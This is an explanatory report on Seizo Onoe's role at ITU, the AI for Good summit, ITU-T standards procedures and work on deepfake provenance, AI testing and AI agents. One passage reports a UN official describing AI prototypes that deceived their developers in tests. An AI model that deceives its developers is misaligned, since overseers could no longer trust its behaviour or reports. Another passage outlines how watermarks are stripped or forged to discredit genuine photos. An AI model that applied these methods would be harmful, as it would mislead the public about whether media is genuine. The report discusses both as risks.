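# Seizo Onoe and the AI for Good Global Summit

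## The summit, ITU and Onoe's office

The AI for Good Global Summit is a yearly conference and exhibition on artificial intelligence in Geneva. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, has organized it since 2017, with some 40 to 50 other UN bodies as partners and the Swiss government as co-convener. Its stated purpose is to find practical uses of AI that advance the Sustainable Development Goals, UN members' 2030 targets on poverty, health, climate and other issues.

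Seizo Onoe, a Japanese telecommunications engineer, has directed ITU's Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB) since January 2023. TSB is the secretariat for ITU's work on technical standards, which are shared specifications that let equipment from different makers work together or give buyers and regulators a common way to test a product. TSB runs the summit's sessions on standards for AI.

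### The summit since 2023

Much of the programme is a showcase. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit 2023 Snapshot report* (2023) lists more than 50 robots, a press conference with eight humanoids, and a start-up contest won by a company that uses AI to help clinicians read ultrasound images. More than 60 ambassadors also met at an invitation-only roundtable, and over 30 senior UN officials met at another.

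The summit's diplomatic side has grown since. ITU held an AI Governance Day before the 2024 summit, according to its *AI for Good Global Summit 2024* (2024). The 2025 summit lasted four days, and ITU (2025) presented governance, skills and standards as its main themes. The 2026 summit ran back to back with the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a separate meeting. The UN General Assembly convened the Dialogue, and ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, led coordination of its secretariat, according to ITU's *Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July* (2026).

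The table lists the four summits held during Onoe's time in office. The 2024 venue comes from *AI for Good Global Summit 2024*, a notice by CLAIRE, a European network of AI researchers. The 2026 attendance comes from ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026).

| Year | Dates | Venue | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6–7 July | Geneva | 2,500 in person, 10,000 online |
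| 2024 | 30–31 May | International Conference Centre Geneva | – |
| 2025 | 8–11 July | Palexpo, Geneva | over 11,000 from 169 countries, jointly with the WSIS+20 event |
| 2026 | 7–10 July | Palexpo, Geneva | over 12,000 from 177 countries, jointly with the WSIS Forum |

The last column is not evidence of fivefold growth, because ITU's totals for 2025 and 2026 combine AI for Good with the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), an older UN process on digital development with its own following. IISD's *Summit discusses moving from wow to how on AI* gives a figure of 30,000 people from 180 countries for 2024, but this counts AI for Good's online community, not the people who came to Geneva. ITU called the 2026 summit the seventh, which is correct only if you exclude 2020 to 2022, when the pandemic kept the programme online.

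The public can register for the summit. In 2026 ITU introduced a participation fee but exempted member states, UN agencies, civil society organizations and anyone under 18, and offered discounts to companies and universities that belong to ITU. Sponsors pay for part of the event. Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, were in the top tier of sponsors that year. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which handled Onoe's candidacy for a second term, and South Korea's science ministry were in the next tier.

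### How ITU makes a standard

None of those tickets gives its holder a say over a standard. Members of ITU's standardization sector, ITU-T, write ITU's standards, which ITU-T calls Recommendations once it has approved them.

ITU has 194 member states, and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organizations have also joined. States belong to the whole of ITU and finance it through their contributions, while everyone else joins by sector. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, is a member of ITU's development sector (Alexander, 2026, *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*), but that membership alone gives it no place in ITU-T. A company that wants to join ITU-T can pay an annual fee as a Sector Member and take part in all of its study groups, the standing committees that do the drafting, each on its own subject. It can also pay less as an Associate and work in a single study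 group. Universities and research institutes pay a reduced rate.

Work on an ITU-T standard starts with a contribution, a document in which a member proposes a new standard or a change to an existing draft. The member submits it to the study group in charge of the subject, which decides whether to take on the work. For example, a network operator that wants a common way to measure how much electricity an AI system in its network uses would submit a proposal, ideally with the support of a few other members. If no member writes a proposal, the work doesn't start, however often people have called for such a standard at conferences.

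A smaller group of experts drafts the text. Each study group divides its subject into what ITU-T calls Questions. A rapporteur leads the work on each Question, and an editor maintains the text. Members send further contributions, argue over wording and revise the draft, often over several meetings. They proceed by consensus, which means that nobody maintains a serious objection, even if some members dislike the draft. A stubborn minority can therefore delay a text for a long time, and experts whose organizations can afford to send them regularly have an advantage over those who attend only once.

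Once the study group considers the draft mature, it goes through one of ITU-T's two approval procedures. Most technical texts go through the faster one, set out in ITU-T's Recommendation A.8. The study group gives its consent, TSB posts the draft online, and members have four weeks to comment, a period known as the last call. If they report nothing more than typing errors, the draft becomes a Recommendation. If they raise substantive issues, the draft is revised and reviewed again, or goes to the next study group meeting for a decision. Associates can help write the text and comment on it, but they can't take part in the final decision.

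Texts with regulatory or policy implications, such as those on telephone numbering, go through the slower procedure. The Director of TSB formally consults the member states, and at least 70 per cent of those that reply must agree to put the draft up for approval. At the meeting that follows, the draft is approved only if no delegation opposes it. Governments therefore decide whether to approve these texts, although companies often write much of them.

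Even after approval, a Recommendation is voluntary unless a law or a contract adopts it, unlike the Radio Regulations, the treaty on radio spectrum and satellite orbits that a different ITU bureau administers. A standard's effect depends largely on whether manufacturers build to it and customers ask for it, and many Recommendations compete with specifications from other bodies. Onoe likewise says on ITU's *TSB Director's Corner* that standardization has real value only when the standards have spread widely.

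Non-members can take part in the earliest stage of ITU's standards work through focus groups, which are temporary groups that explore a new subject and prepare material for a study group. Participation is free and open to all, according to ITU's *AI/ML (Pre-)Standardization*. Past groups have covered AI in health (with the World Health Organization), driving, farming and natural disaster management. At the 2026 summit, ITU announced another on AI agents and how to establish their identity and keep them accountable.

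A focus group cannot approve a standard. It gives its reports to a study group, whose members may turn them into a draft, use parts of them or set them aside. An outsider can therefore shape the early thinking for free, but must become a member or find a sympathetic one to defend those ideas once negotiations over the text begin.

The AI for Good summit has no part in this procedure. Even if every expert there agreed on a method for detecting deepfakes, a member would still need to write it up and take it to a study group. For the 2025 summit, ITU listed as its key outcomes on standards an international initiative on AI in food systems, two publications on how to verify that images and video are authentic, and a searchable database of AI standards from several organizations. These may all be useful to people who write standards, but none of them is a new Recommendation.

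### What the Director can and cannot do

ITU's members set its standards, and Onoe, as Director of TSB, advises them. When he first won the post, ITU (2022) described TSB as responsible for developing international technical standards "through a membership of governments, private companies, and technical experts". The members meet every four years in a World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, which sets up the study groups and gives them their programme. The study groups do the work between assemblies. Under ITU's Convention, one of its founding treaties, the Director takes part in the assembly and the study groups, but only "in an advisory capacity". He can speak and make proposals, but he has no vote and cannot approve a Recommendation that the members have not agreed on or stop one that they have.

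Onoe has the powers of a secretariat head. He manages the staff who prepare meetings and circulate documents, carries out formal consultations, and is accountable for the bureau's spending. According to ITU, the ITU Council, a body of 48 member states that meets every year, oversees the secretariat's activities and policies. Onoe can also bring together people who would not otherwise meet and speak publicly for the standards work, as he does at the summits.

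Onoe's view of the job is clearest in his candidacy paper, which ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin (2025), passed on to the member states in *Candidacy for the Post of Director of the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB)*. Most of the achievements he lists involve bringing people together or managing the bureau. He cites more than 100 meetings a year, gatherings with over 30 senior company executives, a new programme to help developing countries take part in standards work, and a reorganization of the bureau that created a department for "strategic engagement".

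Some of the other entries are less clearly his. He counts the 2024 standardization assembly in New Delhi as a success, citing results such as new resolutions and consolidated study groups. His staff prepared and ran the assembly, but the delegates made those decisions. He also claims credit for promoting AI for Good, including the AI Governance Day and a coalition for AI training, although the summit belongs to ITU as a whole and Bogdan-Martin is its public face.

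The attendance figures he cites are also imprecise. The candidacy paper lists more than 10,000 participants for AI for Good, while a nearly identical list on his campaign page, *ONOE Seizo*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, gives more than 5,000. Neither figure comes with a year, and both should be read with caution because they come from election material.

TSB, as the secretariat, has no vote, but it does have some influence. Its staff help decide which subjects get a workshop and who speaks at it, and a busy expert may well first hear of a gap in the standards there. Onoe can use these workshops to bring a subject to the members' attention, though he cannot make any of them take it up.

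### Onoe's career and elections

Onoe spent four decades in the Japanese telephone industry before he came to Geneva. After a master's degree in electronics engineering at Kyoto University, he joined the state telephone corporation, now NTT, in 1982. Ten years later he moved to its new mobile company, NTT DOCOMO, where he ran radio network development and then research strategy. He was its chief technology officer from 2012 to 2017, according to *Seizo Onoe*, a speaker biography from the mobile trade fair MWC Barcelona. In 2021 NTT put him in charge of its standards strategy.

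Onoe is best known in the industry for LTE, the technology behind fourth-generation mobile networks. DOCOMO advocated it early on, under the name Super 3G, and Onoe was among those who pushed for it. From 2006 to 2011 he also led a Japanese industry group on IMT-Advanced, ITU's name for the fourth generation, according to 日本時事新聞's *ITU電気通信標準化局長に尾上誠蔵氏が再選 2030年末まで2期目* (2026), a Japanese news report on his re-election.

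Companies wrote LTE in 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards bodies, rather than in the ITU-T study groups that Onoe now serves. ITU's radio sector later recognized LTE's successor, LTE-Advanced, as meeting the requirements for 4G. Onoe therefore came to ITU-T with long experience of a worldwide standard, gained largely outside that sector.

Governments elected Onoe to his office. Most UN agencies have one elected head, but ITU has five elected officials: the Secretary-General, a deputy and the directors of three bureaus. Each member state that is not behind on its payments has one vote in a secret ballot, and a candidate needs more than half of the valid votes. In Bucharest on 30 September 2022, Onoe received 93 votes, Bilel Jamoussi of Tunisia 65 and Thomas Zielke of Germany 21. The required majority was 90 (ITU, 2022), so there was no second ballot. Onoe took office on 1 January 2023.

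Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications announced in June 2025 that the government would nominate Onoe again, and he was the only candidate for the post on ITU's list. Member states re-elected him on 13 November 2026 at ITU's conference in Doha. According to 日本時事新聞, neither ITU nor the ministry gave the number of votes in its announcement, so it is unclear whether his support has grown since the Bucharest election.

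Sitting directors can lose re-election. At the same conference, Nele Leosk of Estonia unseated Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe, the head of the development bureau. Alexander, a former US official who worked on internet governance, called the result a stunning upset. Onoe's new term runs from January 2027 to December 2030, and it will be his last as Director because ITU allows two terms in any one post. If the summit stays annual, four more editions will take place during that term.

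## What Onoe has said at the summits

Onoe's speeches at AI for Good usually last about five minutes and make similar points. He tells the audience that standards helped earlier technologies spread and can do the same for AI, and that anyone who wants a say should join ITU's work. He mostly changes just the list of projects from year to year. The exception is 2026, when he wrote about AI agents and about how few countries have the data centres that AI needs.

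### The remarks from 2023 to 2026

Onoe's first summit as Director was in July 2023. ITU's programme for 6 July lists him as a speaker at the final of the Innovation Factory, the summit's start-up competition, but ITU does not appear to have published what he said.

The nearest substitute is *How ITU powers AI action for good* (Onoe, 2023), an article from about six months before the 2024 summit. Onoe wrote that ITU wanted AI to be "a force for good while also doing no harm". He put the most emphasis on introducing people who don't normally work together, such as AI specialists, owners of data and experts in farming or health. His examples of standards were fairly modest: a toolkit for using machine learning in 5G networks, specifications for AI that saves energy in data centres, and a draft protocol for monitoring whether self-driving cars behave safely. He also conceded that ITU had more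 to do before AI health tools reached underserved communities.

Onoe made the economic argument in his speech of 31 May 2024, recorded in a machine-made transcript, Digital Watch's *The role of standards in shaping a safe and sustainable AI-driven future* (2024). He described standards as voluntary commitments and said that working on them together builds trust, which creates "the confidence to continue innovating and investing". He expected standards to take AI to global scale, provided the process of developing them was inclusive and transparent.

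In 2025 Onoe gave two speeches with different emphases. On 9 July he talked about unequal access and said that AI must bring people closer together. The transcript, Digital Watch's *Bridging the AI innovation gap* (2025), credits nearly all of this speech to the host, LJ Rich, and only 31 words to Onoe. Rich introduces him at the start and thanks him at the end, so this is a software error.

Two days later, on the summit's standards day, he made the commercial case. "Standards are global business deals," he said, according to Digital Watch's transcript, *The role of standards in shaping an AI-driven future* (2025). The transcript also quotes him on principles "we want to revive", an error for "live by", the wording in his printed foreword to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*. The foreword repeats much of the speech but omits the line about business deals.

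For 2026 there is an article, and it is the most specific thing he has written about the summit. Onoe (2026), in *AI for Good 2026*, began with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. He noted that automated traffic now makes up more than half of all internet traffic, and argued that standards need to keep pace. (Automated traffic includes ordinary bots such as search-engine crawlers, so the figure doesn't measure AI agents.)

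He then said that only 32 countries have data centres specialized for AI. Developing countries other than China have half of the world's internet users but less than 10 per cent of its data centre capacity, and 90 per cent of Africa's data is stored on other continents. About 2.2 billion people still don't use the internet. Onoe argued that since no country can build every part of AI alone, governments should cooperate on open standards, which would leave them free to choose whom to buy from and on what terms.

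### From standards to social benefit

Onoe has never set out his case in full in one place. He came closest in an article for World Standards Day in October 2025, Onoe, in *Standards capture consensus on technologies for a better world*, where he wrote that good standards create global markets and bring down costs for everyone. Read together with the speeches, it gives an argument in five steps:

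1. A standard records an agreement about how to build, connect or use a technology.
2. The agreement gives companies the confidence to invest.
3. Investment in a single global market brings scale, and scale lowers costs.
4. Lower costs give more people and more countries access.
5. The benefits therefore spread furthest when the process that produces the standards is open to everyone.

The claim about agreement is mostly right, because ITU-T works by consensus. But "business deal" is too strong. A deal normally binds the parties, whereas a company can help write a Recommendation and then sell something incompatible with it.

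Whether agreement on standards leads to investment depends on the product. Before paying for a factory, a phone maker wants to know that its phones will work on other companies' networks. Buyers gain too, because a common standard makes it harder for one supplier to lock them in. AI developers, however, have raised and spent enormous sums without any agreed standard for building or testing a model. Digital Watch's *We are the AI Generation* (2025) reports that Bogdan-Martin cited a forecast of a $4.8 trillion AI market by 2033 when she opened the 2025 summit.

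The lack of a common test may still hold back some AI buyers. A hospital that can't compare two diagnostic systems might reasonably buy neither, and a test would help it decide. Onoe mentioned ITU's work on AI testing in his speech of 11 July 2025, and this work seems to support the argument better than investment in general does.

The step from investment to scale also looks different for AI. A mobile phone is useless without a compatible network, so phones could not have reached a world market without shared specifications. A chatbot needs only an internet connection, and its developer can offer it in most countries at once. AI already benefits from the standards the internet runs on, but it doesn't follow that AI needs a new set of its own to spread.

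Onoe's own figures are strong evidence that scale doesn't guarantee access. Telecommunications is among the most standardized industries in the world, yet 2.2 billion people are still offline. He says this is partly because many people can't afford a smartphone and the electricity supply is unreliable in many developing countries. Telecommunications standards have probably made phones cheaper, but they can't provide the electricity to charge them.

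### How far the precedents carry over

On 11 July 2025 Onoe named networking and multimedia as industries that standards had served well. His colleague Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's Deputy Secretary-General, had pointed to mobile communications in 2023 in *Standards for trustworthy technologies and a green, inclusive future for all*. Standards help networking and multimedia by making systems compatible, so that a call can pass between two operators' networks and a video recorded on one phone can play on another.

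Much of what people want from AI standards is a way to tell whether a system is accurate, fair and safe. That is harder to agree on and to check than whether a radio signal meets its specification, which an engineer can measure. Whether a model is trustworthy depends on what it is for and who is judging, and the answer may change with the next update.

Agents are closer to the mobile case. If one company's agent is to book a hotel room through another company's website, the website needs a way to verify whose agent it is and what it may do. This is a compatibility problem between unfamiliar systems, much like a phone roaming on a foreign network, so Onoe's precedent fits rather well.

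The mobile industry also had 3GPP, the partnership behind LTE, but AI has no equivalent. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has signed a letter of intent with counterparts in Japan and South Korea, covering only preliminary work towards a similar alliance for AI, according to Telecompaper's *ETSI to explore 3GPP-inspired AI standards partnership with Japanese, South Korean peers*.

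LTE, the success Onoe knows best, also does not support the last step of the argument, that wide benefit requires an inclusive process. It spread around the world without going through ITU-T's study groups.

Inclusion may matter more for AI. Bogdan-Martin told the 2025 summit about an app in West Africa that diagnosed sick livestock from photographs. Its developers had trained it on foreign breeds, so it kept getting the diagnosis wrong, and farmers stopped using it. A standard requiring tests on local animals might have revealed the problem, but someone who knew the herds would have had to ask for that requirement.

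### Risks he rarely discusses

Onoe calls for AI that is safe, secure and trustworthy, and he regularly mentions deepfakes and misinformation. He says very little about more extreme dangers. In his 2024 and 2025 speeches and the articles around them, he doesn't discuss people losing control of AI systems or severe misuse, such as using AI to help build weapons.

In his 2026 article, Onoe wrote of the need for "trusted AI behaviour and identity" and welcomed ITU's focus group on AI agents. Constantin (2026) reported in *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* that the group is also meant to keep agents under human control.

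Other speakers in Geneva have been more direct. Bogdan-Martin said in 2025 that she did not consider human extinction the biggest risk, but she described AI prototypes that had deceived their developers in tests. She called this a chilling reminder of the stakes if people build systems they can't fully control. In the week of the 2026 summit, a UN scientific panel presented a report warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to IISD (2026).

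### Skills programmes and competitions

In his speech of 9 July 2025, Onoe said that countries need the capacity and skills to use standards, as well as the standards themselves. Most of the speech was about programmes meant to provide that capacity and those skills.

The programme closest to his bureau's work is Bridging the Standards Gap (formally Bridging the Standardization Gap), which helps developing countries take part in ITU's standards work and use the results. The others belong to AI for Good. At the 2024 summit, ITU announced an AI for Good Impact Initiative. Onoe (2024) described it as a new arm of the platform in *Help us ensure that AI standards create a better world*. The initiative brings together training, regional events, competitions and support for start-ups.

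The training part is the AI Skills Coalition, launched in September 2024 for policymakers and business leaders as well as engineers. Lamanauskas wrote in *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all* that the coalition's website offered more than 50 courses by March 2025. By July that year, the coalition had more than 50 partner organizations. The first regional event took place in New Delhi in October 2024, during ITU's standardization assembly, and Onoe announced another in South Africa for December 2025. In 2026 he added an AI for Good Lab, which is meant to help developing countries combine AI tools with skills, standards and policy.

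ITU has run the competitions since 2020. It sets a problem, and entrants from anywhere try to solve it with machine learning. UNESCO, the World Bank and others supported a contest on climate change, which ended at the UN climate conference in December 2023. Lamanauskas wrote that a winning entry in another contest used neural networks to cut the energy use of 5G base stations by up to 20 per cent.

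Onoe is plainly proud of who enters. In 2024 he said that most competitors were students from developing countries, and in 2025 he said that most were students from Africa, adding, "I find that powerful." He gave no numbers either time, so it's hard to know how many students he meant or whether the different wording reflects a change in who took part.

If he is right, the competitions reach people whom ITU's committees often don't. A student in Nairobi who enters gets practice and perhaps some recognition, but she doesn't help draft a standard, and Onoe has not indicated at the summits how many entrants later join that work. The figures for the other programmes have a similar weakness. They count courses and partners but don't measure whether a ministry that sent its staff on a course now buys or regulates AI any better.

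### Whose voices ITU hears

Onoe said in both 2024 and 2025 that "all participants' voices are heard," and repeated it in the foreword and in his October 2025 article. He pairs this claim with the statement that consensus determines every step. The claim covers only participants, so how much it means depends largely on who can become one.

The UN Human Rights Office (OHCHR) examined that question in *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023). It credited ITU with broader membership than ISO and IEC, which admit one organization per country, but found that only a few civil society organizations belonged to ITU-T's study groups. A major obstacle is that member states can object to particular groups joining. Some experts join a government's delegation instead, which works only as long as they and the government want the same thing.

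Money is another barrier. In 2023 most companies paid 31,800 Swiss francs a year for ITU-T membership, while universities in developing countries paid 1,987.50. Many institutions can afford the lower fee, but members must also pay for an expert who can follow the subject and for travel to long meetings, often for weeks every year.

ITU provides interpretation in the UN's six official languages at the larger sessions, but most of the detailed drafting takes place in English without interpretation. A delegate with weak English can therefore be a full participant formally and still have little influence on the text. Women made up 27 per cent of study group participants in 2022 and 2023. That share is low, but higher than the 15 per cent that OHCHR cites for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the main standards body for the internet.

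OHCHR recommended that ITU reconsider states' power to object to civil society groups. It also asked standards bodies in general to reduce or waive fees, help with travel costs and publish data on who takes part. The Czech Republic brought the findings to ITU's Council in June 2023 in an information document, *OHCHR report*.

ITU's response has been sympathetic but general. Lamanauskas told ITU-T's advisory group shortly before the report came out that ITU could not shy away from human rights and had to keep looking for ways to become more inclusive. In March 2025 he wrote that ITU, ISO and IEC were working with OHCHR to bring human rights into technical standards. Neither statement addresses states' objections or the drafting in English, and Onoe's summit remarks don't mention the report. OHCHR has since begun drafting a follow-up on how standards bodies can take account of human rights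 in practice.

Onoe's claim is therefore true in the narrow sense that people who get into the meetings can speak, and the consensus rule gives them some leverage. But it is poor evidence for his conclusion that the process is inclusive.

Critics have raised the same issue about the summit's stage. Abeba Birhane, who studies AI accountability, told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that organizers pressed her hours before her 2025 keynote to cut references to Gaza, Israel and Palestine from her slides. Coda Story reported that ITU did not deny demanding cuts. Neither account mentions Onoe. Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, published after the keynote, counted 37 speakers from industry and three from civil society among that year's 82 main-stage speakers.

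### Counting AI standards

ITU's leaders often cite the number of AI standards it has published, both in speeches and in articles. ITU's web page about its work in 2024, *Responsible AI*, also includes a count.

| Date | Source | Published | In development |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Onoe, in Digital Watch's transcript | over 100 | around 120 |
| 2024 | ITU | over 100 | over 150 |
| March 2025 | Lamanauskas | 120 | 130 |
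| July 2025 | Bogdan-Martin, in Digital Watch's transcript | over 150 | over 100 |

The published total rose by about half in 14 months. The number in development fell after 2024, which may mean members were finishing drafts faster than they started new ones, but the figures are too rounded to be sure.

None of these sources defines an AI standard. The examples Onoe gave in 2024 were network management, video coding and energy use in networks and data centres, so many of the 150 AI standards may concern AI used inside telecommunications rather than chatbots.

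Onoe has said on ITU's website that standards must spread widely to be of value, and a 2024 interview with him is titled *Spreading Standards in Every Corner of the World*. How widely standards spread is a better measure than how many texts ITU has published, so it matters more how many network operators use its machine learning toolkit, or how many health ministries ask for its tests when they buy AI.

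He has given no such figures at the summits. The closest he came was in 2024, when he said that ITU's competitions were already using some of its standards. That is real use, but it falls far short of the adoption LTE achieved.

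## How the summit's workshops feed standards work

The summit's workshops are one place where TSB can find people who think a new standard is worth writing, and they have grown a good deal since Onoe took office. In 2023 ITU held workshops on machine learning before the summit. In 2024 it included workshops in the summit itself, one of them on AI watermarking and deepfakes. In 2025 there were 13 workshops over all four days of the summit, from 8 to 11 July. The last day was devoted to standards. ITU ran it with ISO and IEC, the two other large international standards bodies, and called it the International AI Standards Exchange.

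Onoe opened the main-stage programme on 11 July. He then joined a panel with the heads of ISO, IEC and the engineers' association IEEE, where ITU presented a new database of AI standards. Bilel Jamoussi, who ran against Onoe in 2022 and is now his deputy, moderated the panel. Onoe also joined the heads of ISO and IEC at a roundtable for 100 leaders from governments, companies and standards bodies.

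The 13 workshops covered subjects from farming and disaster relief to self-driving cars, energy use and AI security. Some sessions were still much like a trade show. In a main-stage talk on cars, for example, Waymo reported 92 per cent fewer injuries to pedestrians over 50 million miles of driverless travel, and Baidu described its robotaxis. ITU's account of the talk does not mention any standard that either company lacks.

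### The route from a session to a standard

Experts present their work at a workshop, ITU publishes a report on what is missing, and a focus group or study group is then meant to address the gaps. A gap can still go unaddressed for years, because a study group needs a written proposal and the speakers have no duty to write one.

ITU's work on AI in health is an early example. A focus group that ITU ran with the World Health Organization (WHO) produced a framework of 36 documents for benchmarking medical AI. At the 2023 summit, the two agencies and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) announced a Global Initiative on AI for Health to build on this framework. The initiative is meant to develop standards, help countries share knowledge and run programmes, initially in 12 to 18 countries.

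Two years later, speakers at the initiative's summit workshop described a tool that tracks childhood malnutrition in India and AI-assisted microscopes for cancer screening in East Africa. ITU doesn't say that either product follows the 36 documents. By 2025 the health work had produced many announcements and publications, but its own experts were still asking for standards. The workshop's list of next steps began with standards for validating medical AI, which is very close to what the focus group had worked on.

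### Watermarks, deepfakes and provenance

Alongside the 2024 workshop on deepfakes, ITU, ISO and IEC announced that they would work together on ways to tell whether a picture, recording or video is genuine. They called the effort the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration. Its members include Microsoft, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the deepfake detection company Deep Media and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video. Another member is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes a widely used specification for recording where a piece of media came from. The collaboration is a forum, so any new standard still has to go through a standards body.

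Two papers came out at the July 2025 summit. The technical paper sorts more than 35 existing standards into provenance, trust and authenticity, media file identifiers, rights declarations, and watermarking. With so many standards already, the sensible next step is probably to make them work together, which ITU names as a priority.

The other paper is for governments. It recommends that they combine prevention (such as labels and watermarks), detection of fakes, and responses such as penalties and a way to dispute a decision. It includes checklists and a table to help regulators choose between voluntary and mandatory rules. A ministry new to the subject could find these very useful. But the paper's overview of possible measures gives the benefits of each and, except for detection, almost none of the ways they fail, which is a serious omission for watermarks and provenance records.

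An image watermark is a pattern too faint for people to see but detectable by software. In one simple scheme, a secret key selects 100,000 pairs of pixels. The AI system that makes the picture brightens the first pixel in each pair by one step on a 256-level scale and darkens the second by one step. The differences within the pairs largely cancel out in an ordinary picture, so their average is close to zero. The average in a marked picture is close to two, which would hardly ever happen by chance over so many pairs. A detector needs the key to know which pixels to compare. Newer systems use neural networks to hide and find subtler patterns.

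Cropping or resizing defeats the simple scheme because the detector compares the wrong pixels. Better watermarks survive that, but an attacker can use a second AI model to redraw the picture, which keeps the scene and often destroys the pattern. People who run an openly available model on their own computers may be able to switch the watermark off. Someone who learns to forge the pattern could also add it to a genuine photograph, such as one of police violence, and then dismiss the photograph as AI-generated.

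Many AI tools also add no watermark, so the absence of one proves very little. The paper for governments cites a fake recording of London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, that circulated in November 2023. A watermark detector could have exposed the recording only if the voice-cloning tool had watermarked it.

A signed provenance record takes the opposite approach and tries to show where a file came from:

1. The camera or editing program records what it did, such as when it took the picture and whether it used AI.
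2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret key.
4. The viewer's software checks the signature against a public certificate, recalculates the hash and compares the two codes.

If someone has changed the picture since it was signed, the codes don't match. An editing program that supports the system can add a new signed entry, so an honest edit appears in the picture's history.

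The record is easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't carry it over, and websites often strip such data when people upload a file. Most genuine pictures have no record either, so a missing record is little reason for suspicion. A signature also can't prove that the scene was real, because anyone can use a signing camera to photograph a deepfake on a screen and get a properly signed picture. Neither method catches a real picture with a false caption, which the policy paper treats as a powerful kind of disinformation in its own right.

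The two methods can partly make up for each other's weaknesses, since a watermark can hold a code that leads back to a lost record. That works only if the image generator, the keeper of the record and the website that displays the picture use compatible formats, so a shared standard would help.

Approval has been slow so far. In June 2026 Study Group 17, ITU-T's security committee, approved ten Recommendations by the slower of ITU-T's two procedures, but did not approve an eleventh text, guidelines for implementing digital watermarks, according to ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026). ITU gives no reason. One delegation can block a text under that procedure, so most members may well have supported it. At the same meeting the group began work on a method for evaluating deepfake detectors. ITU doesn't connect the guidelines or the method with the collaboration.

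Adoption is further along than approval. Some cameras and AI image generators already attach C2PA records to pictures, but little of this is due to the collaboration, because C2PA had started this work before the 2024 summit.

### Testing AI at the 2025 Exchange

Two of the 2025 workshops dealt with how to test AI so that buyers can compare products. ITU's report on the Exchange uses the example of a car dealer who insists that a car is fast, safe and cheap to run but can't give a single figure. A company that wants a chatbot to handle insurance claims has much the same problem, because most of the available figures describe the underlying AI model rather than how well the whole product handles claims.

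One suggestion was a "quality index" for each kind of use, with separate measures such as accuracy and safety. This would be useful, but someone would still have to decide what counts as good enough, and the threshold should presumably differ between a hospital and an online shop.

The speakers described several practical obstacles. Developers may update their models every week, so a certificate that lasts a year soon describes an outdated version. Different laboratories' safety tests are rarely compatible. Japan and the UK had jointly tested whether language models' safeguards hold up in languages other than English, and that work also showed that countries accept different levels of risk.

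The workshops also discussed severe dangers in more depth than Onoe does in his speeches. Atlas Computing, a research organization, warned of catastrophic risks from accidents, misuse and loss of control. It presented an idea for building safety rules into the chips that run advanced AI, with a secure way for several parties to agree on changes to those rules. Another group of participants wanted tests to cover AI's possible role in cyberattacks and biological threats.

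Three of the proposals were concrete enough to follow up:

- **A shared glossary.** ISO, ITU, IEEE and others define terms about risk and evidence in ways that only partly overlap. Someone would map them onto one another in a single open document and ask the standards bodies to check it.
- **A common testing protocol.** The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is leading an effort to link existing laboratories, so that a test in Nairobi carries the same weight in New York.
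- **Technical reports on testing.** These would describe test environments, procedures and ways to manage risk. Participants suggested an ITU focus group as one place to prepare for standards.

A year later, the results inside ITU were partial. In June 2026, Study Group 17 agreed on guidelines for benchmarking the security of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The guidelines come close to the third proposal, but they are a technical report, not a Recommendation. A draft Recommendation on security requirements for AI systems got as far as formal consultation with member states. Both texts concern security, which is only part of what the insurance company wants to know.

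ITU (2026) listed its other active focus groups on AI in July 2026, and none was about testing in general. One was about embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. The 2025 summit held a workshop on embodied AI, but ITU doesn't say whether the workshop led to the focus group. The only follow-up to the glossary so far is a narrower set of definitions for AI agents, which a new focus group is to write.

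Some gaps don't require a new standard. Speakers at the workshop on disasters called for wider use of the Common Alerting Protocol, a format that lets authorities send the same warning through phones, broadcasters and sirens. ITU-T already has a Recommendation for the protocol. The remaining work is to get governments to use it, and another standards workshop can give only limited help with that.

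### The focus group on AI agents

On 9 July 2026, ITU used the summit to launch its Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI. If a traveller lets an agent spend up to 300 francs on a train ticket, the railway's site needs to verify whose agent it is, that the permission is real, and how much it covers. The site also needs to find out before the sale if the traveller withdraws the permission. Constantin reported that many organizations can't say how many agents they run or what each one is allowed to do.

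The group's task is to work out common terms and designs for this kind of check. Its terms of reference, published by ITU, treat trust as something that can change while an agent is working. A website might trust an agent to search for tickets but ask a person to approve the payment, or stop trusting the agent if it starts to behave strangely. The group is also to propose security tests for agents and a plan for future standards.

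One possible task is to adapt X.509, ITU's standard for digital certificates. It is a good example of an ITU-T standard that did become widely used. Websites use X.509 certificates to prove their identity to browsers, and C2PA uses them for its signatures.

The terms of reference exclude the protocols that agents use to communicate, the governance of AI, and national digital identity schemes. These limits may make the work manageable, but they leave some of the hardest decisions to others. For example, the group could specify how a person's permission reaches a website without settling who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

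Study Group 17 approved the group in June, before the public heard about it at the summit. ITU's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), a letter to the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes the process. Secure Identity Alliance's *SAVE THE DATE! Paris Week 2026* (2026), a notice from an industry association that supports the group, gives the date of the group's first meeting.

| Date | Event |
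|---|---|
| 30–31 March 2026 | First workshop on digital identity for people and agents, Geneva |
| 2 June 2026 | Second workshop, Geneva |
| 1–10 June 2026 | Study Group 17 meets in Geneva and approves the focus group |
| 9 July 2026 | Launch and third workshop at the AI for Good summit |
| 30 November–1 December 2026 | First meeting of the focus group, scheduled for UNESCO in Paris |
| 19 January 2027 | Second meeting, planned for Geneva |
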